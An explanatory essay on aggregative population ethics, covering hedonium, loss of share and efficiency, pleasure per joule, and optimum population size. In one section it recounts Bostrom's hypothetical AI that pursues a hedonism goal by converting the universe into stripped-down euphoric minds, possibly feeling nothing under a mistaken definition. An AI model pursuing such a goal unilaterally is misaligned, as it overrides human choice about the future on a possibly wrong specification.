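# How narrow the best arrangement of matter is on ethical views that add up value

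## Adding up value, and why one arrangement of matter comes out best

Some ethical views judge an outcome by adding up a quantity over everyone in it. The best known is classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness. On these views, a fixed stock of matter and energy seems to have one ideal use, repeated everywhere, and most other futures, including kind and happy ones, seem to lose nearly all the possible value. This raises the questions of whether that conclusion really follows and whether it would be a reason to reject the views.

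Suppose a civilisation has enough energy to run a million minds. Its engineers can choose among a thousand kinds of happy life, all of which need the same energy. One kind contains 101 units of happiness and each of the others contains 100. If only happiness counts, and it adds up, the engineers do best by running the 101-unit life a million times, because any mixture would contain less happiness in total.

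An even mixture isn't much worse, though. A civilisation that ran a thousand minds of each kind would lose just under one per cent of the happiness it could have had, and few people would call that a disaster. The losses become alarming only if the best life is far ahead of the rest. If the best life had 100,000 units of happiness and the others had 100 each, the same mixture would keep about 0.2 per cent of the maximum. One arrangement comes out best because of the way these views add up value, but whether nearly everything else is a waste depends on how much better it is than the others.

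In *The Saturation View*, a draft that the research organisation Forethought published in April 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that almost every existing theory of the value of populations favours repeating a single life. On these theories, he argues, the best use of fixed resources is to make as many copies as possible of whichever life gives the most value per unit of resources.

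### What the views add up

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. It is narrower than a theory of right action, since someone can think that an outcome would be best but that bringing it about would be wrong, perhaps because it would mean breaking a promise or killing someone. The argument about arrangements of matter concerns only axiology.

Most of these views add up welfare, which is how well a life or experience goes for the being who has it. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how hard it is to reach a very good future, sets out the main accounts of welfare. Hedonists think welfare consists of pleasant experience and the absence of unpleasant experience. Preference-satisfactionists think it consists of getting what one wants. On an objective-list view, goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also make a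 life go better, regardless of how much pleasure they bring.

An aggregative view finds the value of an outcome by adding up the value of its parts. The simplest is the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article on how to judge outcomes in which different people exist, counts it among five major approaches. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the general form of which the total view is one case. Take each being's welfare w, pass it through some function f, and add up the results over everyone who exists:

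V = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

If f(w) = w, this is the total view. If f(w) = w − c, it is a critical-level view, on which a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some level c. If f rises more and more slowly as w increases, it is prioritarianism, on which a gain counts for more the worse off the recipient is.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by their average welfare, is not in this family. Tarsney and Thomas imagine ten billion people at welfare 1, and a choice between raising them all to 2 and adding new people at 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, raising the existing people is always better, because no number of new people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2.

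This difference comes from separability. An axiology is separable if people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. If X is better than Y, then X plus some bystanders is better than Y plus the same bystanders. The average view is not separable. A new person at welfare 3 improves a world whose average is 2 and worsens a world whose average is 5, so the case for having a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. As MacAskill writes in the Forethought draft, philosophers often count this kind of dependence against a view. Adding up value avoids it, which is one of the attractions of adding.

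### From independent parcels to one best use

The argument about matter needs the same independence for resources that separability gives for people. Moorhouse and MacAskill divide an outcome into parcels, each a quantity of resources in some region of space and time. They call a view linear if the most value obtainable grows in proportion to the resources available. They hold that linear views, and only linear views, are separable in resources at large enough scales, meaning that each parcel adds its value regardless of what happens in the others. A parcel's value-efficiency is the value it yields per unit of resource, which for a hedonist might be pleasure per joule.

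In its notes, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* restricts the claim of linearity to things that matter in themselves. A tenth coat does less for its owner than the first one did, but this doesn't contradict linearity, because a coat is only a means to welfare. *No Easy Eutopia* also allows that a bigger civilisation might get more out of each joule, for instance through specialisation and trade, but assumes that such effects level off at very large scales, where the universe is much the same everywhere.

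Given independent parcels, the central step takes a few lines. Suppose the budget is R joules and there are n possible uses. Use i receives rᵢ joules and has value-efficiency eᵢ. Total value is then

V = r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ, where r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = R.

If e\* is the highest efficiency, no term in the sum can exceed rᵢe\*, so V cannot exceed Re\*. V reaches Re\* only when every joule goes to a use with efficiency e\*, and that use is the best arrangement. Moving a joule there from a use with lower efficiency e adds e\* − e to V, however many joules have already moved, so V keeps rising until all of them have.

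On a linear view, the billionth copy of a blissful hour adds exactly as much value as the first. This is unlike everyday choice, in which a shopper with a fixed sum of money buys soap as well as bread because she would rather have soap than a fifth loaf.

Each linear view has its own best arrangement of matter. For a hedonist who holds the total view, it is hedonium, which is matter in whatever form produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave its size open. It could be a planet that lasts for epochs, or a short, simple experience of bliss on a computer as big as a sugar cube.

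The proof is short because it assumes a lot. It assumes that every use draws on one fixed budget and that the best arrangement can be repeated without limit. If that arrangement could absorb only part of the budget, the rest would go to the second-best one. With two scarce resources, the best use can be a mixture. Suppose a civilisation has 100 joules and 100 kilograms, and one kind of mind needs 2 joules and 1 kilogram to produce a unit of value, while another needs 1 joule and 2 kilograms. Either kind alone produces 50 units before a resource runs out, but the two in equal numbers produce about 67. The conclusion still holds, but the arrangement to repeat is now a pair of minds, one of each kind.

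Some use must also reach the highest efficiency. If the possible efficiencies ran 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on without end, no arrangement would be best, though many would be close enough for any practical purpose. If efficiency had no upper limit, there would be no maximum, so an arrangement's value could not be expressed as a fraction of it. Neither problem arises if a parcel can be arranged in only finitely many ways.

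The assumption most open to dispute is that parcels don't affect one another's value. A reader who replied to the newsletter summary of Forethought's *The Saturation View* argued that in a universe containing only copies of one happy person, the friends that person seems to have would not exist, which would make the copies much worse off on a preference or objective-list account. Bigger parcels solve part of this problem, since a parcel can hold two people if friendship needs two, or a planet if a good life needs a society. But if the value of each parcel depends on how it differs from all the others, no parcel smaller than the whole universe is big enough. MacAskill, who thinks variety is good in itself, accepts that this means giving up separability.

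Several uses might also tie for the top. Any division of the budget among them would be equally good, so the best future need not be uniform. The derivation excludes only uses below e\*. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider an exact tie unlikely. Near-ties matter more in practice, because choosing the slightly worse option loses very little value, as with the lives at 100 and 101 units.

### Loss of share and loss of efficiency

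Now take three uses that yield 1, 10 and 1,000 units of value per joule, and a budget of 300 joules.

| How the 300 joules go | Total value | Part of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| All to the 1,000-unit use | 300,000 | 100% |
| 100 joules to each use | 101,100 | 33.7% |
| All to the 10-unit use | 3,000 | 1% |
| All to the 1-unit use | 300 | 0.1% |

The even split keeps a third of the value, almost entirely because a third of the joules went to the best use. The other 200 joules added 1,100 units, about one per cent of what the split achieved. The shortfall is a loss of share, meaning value lost because only part of the resources goes to the best arrangement. Leaving resources unused also counts as a loss of share. Such a loss has a limit. A future that puts a third of its resources into the best arrangement keeps at least a third of the value, as long as nothing in the remainder is actively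 bad.

A future that puts every joule into the 10-unit use loses 99 per cent of the achievable value, even though that use is ten times as efficient as the poorest option. This is a loss of efficiency, which arises when resources go to an arrangement that yields less value per joule than the best one.

One formula covers both. If a share s of the resources goes to the best arrangement, and the rest runs on average at a fraction q of the best efficiency, the future keeps

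s + (1 − s)q

of the maximum. In the even split s is one third and q is 0.0055, which gives the 33.7 per cent in the table. When q is that small, a future needs to give nearly half its resources to the best arrangement to reach half the maximum. When q is above one half, a future can ignore the best arrangement completely and still get there.

The distinction affects how one judges a divided future. Suppose ten groups each receive a tenth of the universe. If one of them builds the best arrangement, at least a tenth of the possible value is achieved, provided the other nine do no harm. If none of them builds it, the value of the future depends entirely on q.

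### Scoring a future by gambles

We need a scale to say that one outcome has half the value of another. On the total view, we can count units of welfare, but many moral views have no units, only judgements that one thing is better than another. Moorhouse and MacAskill build a scale from such judgements by applying them to gambles.

They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. They define extinction as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor taking its place, and a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, on a well-informed estimate of the probabilities. The value of any other future F is the probability p at which a guarantee of F is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of a best feasible future and extinction otherwise. So if a future is worth 0.3, having it for certain is just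 as good as a 30 per cent chance of a best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction.

A mostly-great future has at least half the value of a best feasible one. A near-best future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of that value. Value doesn't jump at either threshold, because the scale is defined so that going from 10 to 20 per cent is worth as much as going from 45 to 55 per cent.

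The method works for any view whose ranking of gambles meets John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility theory. The ranking must compare every pair of gambles and be transitive, so that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles must not reverse their order. And if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Any ranking that meets these conditions corresponds to a numerical scale that is fixed once someone chooses the zero and the unit, as with temperature. Some reasonable views don't meet them because they leave certain outcomes incomparable. In the notes to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call the demand for complete comparability "a very substantive assumption".

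They also distinguish hoping for a gamble from choosing it. A person may think a gamble is better than a sure thing, and hope the world turns out to face the gamble, but still think it wrong to take that risk on behalf of everyone else.

The total view now has two scales, the sum of welfare and the gamble score. They can differ because ranking certain outcomes by total welfare does not settle how to rank uncertain ones. Suppose a future contains 1 per cent of the welfare of the best feasible future. If a gamble is as good as its expected total (the average of the possible totals, weighted by their probabilities), that future scores 0.01. If we average the square roots of the totals instead, it scores 0.1, although the ranking of certain outcomes is the same.

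Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) show in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* that weak dominance conditions, together with some further axioms, imply that gambles should be ranked by expected total welfare. One of these conditions is, roughly, that an option is better than another if it would turn out better whatever happens by chance. Anyone who accepts the axioms can use the fraction of summed welfare as the gamble score, provided that extinction leaves a total of zero.

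The percentile in the definition matters because a best feasible future can fall short of the physical maximum. Suppose that even the luckiest realistic future used half its resources for the 1,000-unit use and wasted the rest, averaging 500 units per joule. The even split, which averages 337, would then score 0.67 instead of 0.34 and count as mostly great. Reading the table's percentages as scores assumes that a best feasible future puts nearly all its resources into the best arrangement.

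### When the target counts as narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill define a narrow target by probability. They consider the ways the future could go if humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcomes as such. The target is narrow if mostly-great futures are very unlikely among these, say below 1 per cent. The second condition separates the size of the target from how well people aim at it, since a society that wanted the best arrangement and knew what it was might hit even a tiny target.

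The derivation does not settle how wide the target is. If the three uses yielded 900, 950 and 1,000 units per joule, there would still be exactly one best arrangement, and every joule spent elsewhere would still lose value, but any way of spending the whole budget would achieve at least 90 per cent of the maximum. With yields of 1, 10 and 1,000, a future reaches half the maximum only by giving roughly half its joules to the top use.

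So the width of the target depends on how value-efficiency varies across the uses a civilisation is likely to choose. The target is narrow when few of those uses are at least half as efficient as the best one. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely uses, one of which yields 1,000 units per joule while the others yield almost nothing. A civilisation that picks one use at random and repeats it everywhere has a 1 per cent chance of a mostly-great future. A civilisation that spreads its resources evenly over all hundred is certain to get about 1 per cent of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the real distribution is probably fat-tailed, with a few extreme cases accounting for much of the total, and they argue for that as a separate premise.

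## Pleasure per joule

The hedonist's version of the total view is the simplest to test. It scores an outcome by its pleasure minus its pain. On this view, how much better the best arrangement of matter is than the others is partly an engineering question, because it depends on how much pleasure a joule can produce.

The utilitarian Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined a social mechanics to match celestial mechanics, in which each soul would realise "the maximum energy of pleasure". The researcher Carl Shulman (2012) took the idea more literally in a short blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He treated hedonium as computing hardware optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and called the equivalent for pain dolorium. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium* credits him with introducing that word. Some writers prefer "utilitronium",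 which can mean the same thing or, more broadly, whatever a theory treats as the final bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences. The philosopher David Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, thinks classical utilitarians seem committed to converting all accessible matter into utilitronium, and to launching self-replicating probes that would spread it at close to the speed of light.

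### Shulman's argument

Shulman starts by pointing out that the Sun's output is several orders of magnitude greater than the energy that goes into life on Earth, a point for which he cites an earlier paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The gap is even wider if we count only the energy that powers animal nervous systems, where pleasure and pain presumably arise.

Shulman argues that very efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems (software that reproduces what the nervous system does) with much less energy than the animals use. Designers could then streamline the software, keeping only the features that produce the most pleasure from a given amount of hardware.

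He concludes that if a civilisation colonised the galaxy and spent a nontrivial part of its resources on hedonium or dolorium, human and animal life would be a negligible part of the total. He adds that even advanced computers optimised for other tasks "would seem to be orders of magnitude less important".

The cautious remark about other computers matters most for the narrowness of the target, because it implies that a civilisation could use the whole galaxy, run it well, fill it with happy digital people, and still miss nearly all the pleasure it could have produced. This is a stronger claim than that a galaxy full of bliss contains more pleasure than one inhabited planet, which would also be true of a galaxy full of ordinary happy people. Shulman does not estimate the size of the loss.

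### How much of the Sun people use

The energy gap is easy to put a number on. The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 100 watts, so the bodies of eight billion people use about 8 × 10¹¹ watts between them. Dividing the Sun's output by that figure gives

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 4.75 × 10¹⁴,

or roughly 475 trillion. In one second the Sun gives off as much energy as all those bodies would use in 15 million years.

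Most of the gap arises because the Earth is small and 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Human metabolism uses power equal to about one part in 200,000 of the light that arrives.

None of this involves hedonium. A civilisation that caught all the sunlight and lived on it as ordinary flesh-and-blood people could have 475 trillion times today's population, if we ignore the energy that farms, homes and transport need. Today's failure to use that light is a loss of share. Hedonium would add a gain in efficiency, and this has two parts that are worth keeping separate. Let a be the factor by which better hardware cuts the energy cost of running a given mind, and b the further factor gained by redesigning the mind for pleasure alone. If an emulated person enjoys life as much as a biological one, the possibilities around a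 single star look like this:

| Use of the Sun's output | Pleasure, with today's total as 1 | Part of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Eight billion people on Earth | 1 | 1/(4.75 × 10¹⁴ × a × b) |
| Biological people using all of it | 4.75 × 10¹⁴ | 1/(a × b) |
| Emulated people using all of it | 4.75 × 10¹⁴ × a | 1/b |
| Hedonium using all of it | 4.75 × 10¹⁴ × a × b | 1 |

The factor of 475 trillion greatly lowers the score of any future that stays on one planet, but it cancels out when comparing two civilisations that both use the whole star. The hardware factor a cancels out too if both run on equally good computers. A society of happy emulated people would then fall short of the maximum only by the factor b. If redesign doubled the pleasure from each joule, that society would reach half the maximum and count as mostly great, provided that the best feasible future is close to the maximum.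 If redesign multiplied the pleasure a millionfold, it would reach a millionth of the maximum.

So for a hedonist who expects the future to be digital, the narrowness of the best arrangement of matter depends mainly on b, which nobody has measured.

### What an optimiser would leave out

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) gives the fullest short description of where a large b might come from. He imagines an AI system whose final goal is hedonism, so it sets out to fill the universe with hedonium. The system makes matter that is ideal for computing and uses it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it omits every faculty that pleasure doesn't require. It might simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, executive function and language.

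The system can also save energy in how it runs what is left. It might model the mind coarsely, ignoring the lower-level activity of neurons. It might store the results of frequent computations in a lookup table instead of repeating them. Many minds might also share most of the machinery that produces them, though it is then unclear whether they count as many minds.

These savings multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the reward circuitry accounts for 1 per cent of a mind's computation, a coarse simulation needs 1 per cent as much computing as a fine one, and an ordinary happy person has on average a tenth of the pleasure that the circuitry could sustain. Then b is 100 × 100 × 10, or 100,000, so a civilisation of happy emulated people would have a hundred-thousandth of the possible pleasure, even though no single step is outlandish.

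The result is fragile because it depends on multiplying these factors. If pleasure needs a whole brain's worth of activity, the first factor falls from 100 to 1. If pleasure also depends on fine neuronal detail, the second factor also falls to 1, and b is only 10. In Bostrom's description, the system takes only those shortcuts that do not spoil the pleasure "according to its definition of pleasure". A system with a mistaken definition could therefore fill the universe with machinery that feels nothing.

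Which shortcuts are safe depends on what consciousness requires, which is very uncertain. The EA Forum post *illusionists should try to build hedonium* points out that nobody has built hedonium, tried to build it or even drawn up a blueprint. The post favours illusionism, the theory that experiences are real but lack the special private and indescribable properties that many philosophers ascribe to them, and gives it a probability of about 60 per cent. On this theory a pleasure is a physical state with a certain role in the mind, so neuroscience could in principle find the system that has pleasure and uses the least energy. If consciousness instead requires living neurons, computers can't produce any pleasure, and the last two rows of the table don't apply. There would still be a best arrangement, perhaps something like a well-fed piece of neural tissue, but it might produce only slightly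 more pleasure per joule than a happy animal.

### Whether happiness needs a world to be about

Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, argues that such stripped-down minds would not be happy at all. To show that a label inside a program does not make the program happy, he begins with a deliberately crude example, a program that holds a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and keeps repeating that it has ultimate happiness. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the same program would become a description of ultimate misery, though nothing in the machine had changed.

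Armstrong thinks a mind's symbols get their meaning from their fit with a reality outside it, which shows up as some ability to predict events. A happy mind that builds on the memory of an earlier joy must therefore have a real capacity to form, retrieve and use memories. A pointer to a memory module that never runs would be just another label, since someone could change what it points to without changing the program. This counts directly against leaving out memory, and probably against some uses of lookup tables.

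Armstrong sees a bigger problem with expectation. To expect something is to be open to surprise, so a mind with expectations must sometimes be right and sometimes wrong. If a civilisation runs the same hour of the same mind trillions of times, each expectation in that hour is right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong doubts that it is still an expectation. He also asks what happens to a person whose sense of self includes being able to explore if copies fill the universe and leave no room for exploring.

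These requirements leave a large population of varied, extremely happy agents who interact, learn and explore. Armstrong says he would probably not object to that, though he doubts "hedonium" is the right word for it. In the table's terms, his argument limits b. A happy emulated society already has memory, surprise and exploration, so if the best arrangement needs them too, the two may not differ very much.

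The argument is stronger for some pleasures than for others. Joy at a friend's success is about something, so a mind that feels it needs some understanding of friends and success. Pearce notes that orgasmic bliss has no intentional object, meaning that it isn't about anything. If such a feeling has no content, it doesn't depend on symbols having the right meaning. Animals also seem able to enjoy warmth or food without a humanlike understanding of the world. So even if Armstrong is right that a bare happiness counter feels nothing, the real pleasure that takes the least energy might need a mind no more complex than a mouse's, and a hedonist who counts only the feeling would have no reason to build a more complex one.

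### Pain on the same scale

A universe that can contain hedonium can contain dolorium too. Shulman writes H for the pleasure per joule of hedonium and D for the pain per joule of dolorium. If a civilisation spends x joules on one and y on the other, the net total is approximately

V = xH − yD.

Shulman expects by default that H = D. He argues that pleasure and pain make similar demands on the hardware, so far as both require access to conscious reflection and links to memory and decision-making. The worst injuries feel worse than the best pleasures feel good, which may lead people to think that pain can inherently be more intense. Shulman attributes the difference to evolution. An animal loses far more offspring by dying than it can gain from one act of sex, so natural selection made injury hurt more than sex pleases. Engineers maximizing pleasure would not be selecting for reproductive success,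 so the imbalance need not carry over to what they build.

He infers from H = D that things look good for a hedonist of this kind, since the future is positive as long as it contains moderately more hedonium than dolorium, which even weak benevolence might achieve. But a positive future can still be far worse than the best one. A galaxy that spent 5 per cent of its energy on hedonium, 1 per cent on dolorium and the rest on things that feel nothing would be better than extinction but would reach only 4 per cent of the maximum value.

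The ratio of D to H also affects how much dolorium a mostly-great future can contain. Suppose every joule goes to either hedonium or dolorium, and the best feasible future is all hedonium. If D equals H, dolorium can take up a quarter of the energy before the total falls below half the maximum. If D is ten times H, the limit is about 4.5 per cent, and if D is a hundred times H, it is about half of one per cent. The range of mostly-great futures is therefore narrower if a joule can produce more pain than pleasure.

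The writer Gwern, commenting on the post, argued that pain is easier to produce than pleasure. Far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and neuroscience suggests that pleasure is hard to induce, whereas stimulating peripheral nerves easily produces horrific pain. Shulman replied that this was the kind of evolutionary evidence he had already set aside. Gwern answered that his point was about entropy, the physical measure of disorder. If pleasure goes with orderly states and pain with disorderly ones, pleasure will always take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman agreed that a working body is more orderly than a failing one, but said that evolution had attached pain to the failures and that an artificial mind could attach its feelings to different states.

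Shulman's argument seems stronger, at least for minds with no link to the outside world. A further comment argued that a mind with true information about the universe, and goals for it, can reach high utility only if the universe is in good order, so satisfying that mind takes as much work as putting the universe in order. This is a problem for the view that getting what one wants makes life go well, but not for pure hedonism, because a feeling can be pleasant without representing anything accurately.

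Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, accepted the symmetry but doubted that either substance would exist in quantity. He argued that if colonists compete without much coordination, those who use resources for bliss will lose out to those who use them to reproduce. He also expected hedonium and dolorium to appear together, because a faction that wants to create pleasure gives its rivals a reason to threaten torture. Someone replied by asking whether promises of extreme pleasure might be just as common. Competition among colonists wouldn't change which arrangement is best, but it would make it less likely that anyone builds it, which narrows the target in Moorhouse and MacAskill's sense. This effect is limited, because if fewer than one future in ten thousand contained much hedonium, the best feasible future would itself contain little.

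In *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, written for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding objects that Shulman never justifies the words "by symmetry". He thinks it plausible that no experience is better than a wholly undisturbed one, a position with roots in Epicurus. If so, there is no H to compare with D. Adding up the value of experiences can then never give a total above zero, and a universe full of euphoria is no better than an empty one. Hedonism leads to hedonium only with the extra premise that pleasure is a positive good.

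### Counting fearons and pridons

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) accepts that engineers could create beings with more pleasure and more pain than any human has, but objects that "pleasure per joule" may not mean anything. To compare the energy efficiency of fear and pride, for example, someone might propose counting units of fear, called fearons, and units of pride, called pridons. They would have to define both units before they could say which takes more joules to produce. Knutsson thinks hedons and dolors, the units of pleasure and pain in Shulman's post, have much the same problem.

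Knutsson doubts whether pleasure and pain come in quantities that anyone can add, subtract or divide by joules, so better instruments would not settle the question. Temperature differences do come in such quantities, whether or not anyone has a thermometer, but he does not think anyone has shown the same for feelings.

One of the main proposals in the literature takes the just-noticeable difference as the unit of pleasure. An experimenter strengthens a mild pleasure until the subject can just tell that it has changed, and that step counts as one hedon. Knutsson thinks this unit is already imprecise for people and even less precise for fish. It is also easy to game with optimised hardware, because engineers told to maximise just-noticeable differences would build whatever registers the most steps for the least energy. Such a machine might pass through a million finely graded levels and still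 seem, to an observer who understood it, to enjoy itself less than a person eating breakfast. What counts as hedonium would then depend on the specification, which might have little to do with the pleasure that made hedonism attractive.

Shulman also appeals to evidence, such as the choices that agents make and the number of neuron-equivalents involved. Knutsson replies that to compare the neurons behind a quantity of pleasure with those behind an equal quantity of pain, one must already know what makes the quantities equal. He also assumes Shulman means the choices of existing humans and animals, and asks how these support a claim about the best possible hardware.

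He raises a similar worry about Shulman's suggestion that we distinguish traditional utilitarians from negative-leaning ones by how they would trade hedonium against dolorium. Two people might make different trades because one gives pain more moral weight, or because one thinks dolorium takes less energy to run. The usual definition separates the moral disagreement from the technical one, because it depends only on how much weight a given quantity of pain has relative to the same quantity of pleasure.

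Even with agreed units, H and D would leave out the resources and difficulty involved in making the hardware and its software. Pain machines could take far fewer resources to build than pleasure machines even if both ran equally efficiently. The omission also affects the comparison with ordinary minds. If each joule that hedonium runs on requires nine more for manufacture, its effective efficiency is a tenth of H. Maintenance may add another overhead. Pearce argues that intelligence depends on sensitivity to good and bad signals, so a uniformly blissful mind could not look after anything, including itself. If so, something less blissful would have to maintain the hedonium, and the best arrangement would include both.

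### What is left without units

If pleasures have no quantities at all, as the strongest form of Knutsson's objection holds, then no future loses 99.9 per cent of the possible pleasure, because there is no such percentage. But the same objection would stop a classical utilitarian from saying whether relieving one person's migraine is worth more than giving ten people an afternoon at the beach. It therefore undermines classical utilitarianism itself, not just the claim that the view's best arrangement of matter is narrow.

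In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen defends dimensionalism, the theory that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single hedonic dimension, much as hot and cold are opposite ends of one scale. If he is right, it makes sense to put pleasure and pain on one scale, but the theory by itself doesn't supply a unit that an engineer could use on a new kind of hardware.

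Part of the narrowness claim doesn't need a unit of pleasure. Suppose two experiences are equally pleasant, minute for minute, but one uses a thousandth of the energy. A fixed supply of energy then yields a thousand times as many minutes of that experience. If equally pleasant minutes have equal value, a civilisation that chooses the other experience gets exactly one thousandth of the value it could have had. We can calculate this ratio from energy use alone, without knowing how many hedons a minute contains. The same is true of any of Bostrom's shortcuts that leaves the pleasure unchanged, so reductions in energy use alone could support a large b. A unit becomes necessary when a design makes the pleasure more intense, because someone then has to say whether it is twice or two hundred times as good.

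The weak point is the judgement that two experiences are equally pleasant. Engineers could switch off a mind's faculties one at a time and ask the subject after each step whether the pleasure had changed. But this method fails once they switch off language, because the subject can no longer answer, or memory, because the subject can no longer compare the experiences. Both faculties are on Bostrom's list. The engineers would then have to rely on a theory of pleasure, and their choice of machine might depend on which theory they used.

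Pleasures might also be only partly comparable. Perhaps a warm bath is better than a tepid one, but neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a good joke. An optimiser could still reject every wasteful way of producing each kind of pleasure. It would be left with several arrangements, none better than the others, and each might be as hard to hit as a single best arrangement would be.

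Even a hedonist with a perfect unit of pleasure could not tell from H what hedonium feels like. Knutsson stresses that hedonism maximises the sum of pleasure, whatever its intensity, and Vinding adds that the pleasure in the most efficient matter could be extremely faint. Philip Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, argues that experiences also differ in size, so that one of two equally intense pleasures can contain more welfare because there is more of it, somewhat as one visual field can be larger than another. Knutsson leaves open whether optimised hardware would produce more pleasure per joule through a few intense experiences or many mild ones. The answer depends on how fast the energy needed rises as an experience gets better.

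## Many modest lives or few excellent ones

A civilisation with a fixed supply of energy also has to decide how much of it each life gets. It could support an enormous population in modest comfort or a small one in luxury. On the total view, the right balance depends on how much welfare each extra unit of energy adds to a life.

Call the budget R, and suppose that every life uses c units and has welfare w(c). There are then R/c lives, with a total welfare of

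(R/c) × w(c) = R × w(c)/c.

Since R is fixed, the total is highest when w(c)/c, the value-efficiency of a single life, is highest. *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1997) studies choices of this kind. On the total view, doubling the resource doubles the best population size and leaves each person's share unchanged.

In *Optimum population size*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves makes three assumptions about w: more resources always make a person better off, each further unit helps less than the one before, and welfare is negative below some positive amount of resources, c₀. Everyone gets the same share because of the second assumption, which implies that moving a unit from a richer person to a poorer one adds more welfare than it removes.

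On a graph of a life's welfare, w(c), against its share of resources, c, the slope of a straight line from the origin to a point on the curve is the welfare per unit of resources at that point. The best share is where the steepest such line touches the curve. There the last unit spent on a life adds as much welfare as the average unit, so w(c) = c × w′(c), where w′(c) is the welfare that one more unit would add. With a smaller share, an extra unit adds more than the average, so it would be better to have fewer people and give each of them more. With a larger share, the last unit adds less than the average and would do more good in a new life.

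### A forgiving peak

Suppose that w(c) = ln c, the natural logarithm of c. Welfare is then zero at one unit, and each doubling of resources adds the same amount. The best share is e, or about 2.72 units, which gives everyone a welfare of 1. A budget of a million units allows these populations, among others:

| Units per life | Lives | Welfare of each | Total welfare | Part of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
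| 1.36 | 736,000 | 0.31 | 226,000 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 368,000 | 1.00 | 368,000 | 100% |
| 5.44 | 184,000 | 1.69 | 311,000 | 85% |
| 20 | 50,000 | 3.00 | 150,000 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.91 | 6,900 | 2% |

Giving everyone double the best share produces 85 per cent of the maximum welfare, and giving everyone half the best share produces 61 per cent. Any share between about 1.3 and 14.5 units produces at least half the maximum, so the richest population in this range has about eleven times as much per person as the poorest. If the best feasible future is close to the maximum, all the populations in this range count as mostly great.

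Small errors in how much each person gets barely reduce the total, because the curve is nearly flat at its peak. Giving each person 5 per cent too much lowers the total by about 0.1 per cent, and giving 10 per cent too much lowers it by about 0.4 per cent, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. The same is true near the top of any smooth peak, though if the peak were sharper, smaller errors would cause serious losses.

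A large error, however, can lose almost all of the value. Suppose that eight billion people divided the Sun's whole output equally. Each would have 475 trillion times as much energy as a human body uses. If we count a body's energy as one unit and still measure welfare by the logarithm of energy, each person's welfare would be about 34, far higher than anyone's in the table, but the total would be about two ten-trillionths of the maximum. The total is so small, even though these people use all the energy, because nearly every joule adds very little to anyone's welfare.

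Unless the mistake is that large, a smooth tradeoff between quantity and quality doesn't make the target narrow. Narrowness has to come from something else, such as several independent choices whose losses multiply, or a threshold. If a life were worthless below 10 units, had a welfare of 100 at 10 units and gained nothing from more, then giving each life 20 units would keep half the maximum value, but giving each 9.9 units would keep none.

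A fat-tailed distribution of designs would do the same. Suppose a mind with c units has welfare a × ln c, where a is 1,000 for one rare kind of mind and 1 for all others. The best share is still 2.72 units per mind for every kind. A civilisation that chose a common kind would get at most a thousandth of the possible welfare, even if it gave each mind the best share.

### Muzak and potatoes

The best-known objection to the total view concerns the same trade-off without a fixed budget. Derek Parfit's *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986) compares ten billion people with a very high quality of life to a much larger population, Z, whose lives are barely worth living. People in Z never suffer, but all they have is muzak and potatoes. If Z is large enough, it contains more total welfare, just as enough bottles with a drop of milk in each can hold more than a few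 full ones, so the total view implies that Z would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, and he thought most people would have to reject the total view to avoid it.

Parfit points out in a note that much of what each person uses only brings them up to the level at which life becomes worth living, and this part adds nothing to the total. So Z, in which everyone has a life barely worth living, is not necessarily the best use of a fixed budget, even though an extra unit of resources does most for the worst off.

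In the logarithmic example, people with 1.01 units each would have lives close to muzak and potatoes. A million units would support about 990,000 of them, and together they would have 2.7 per cent of the possible welfare, hardly more than the thousand people in luxury at the bottom of the table would have.

Greaves uses Michael Huemer's distinction between theoretical and practical versions of the conclusion. The theoretical version says that for any population of people with excellent lives, some possible Z, however large it has to be, would be better. The practical version says that for any feasible population, there is a better feasible one in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. The total view implies the first but, on realistic assumptions, not the second. Greaves adds that the best share is unlikely to be more than a few times c₀, which will trouble anyone who thinks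 people in an ideal world should have many times the minimum. She doubts that intuition demands this.

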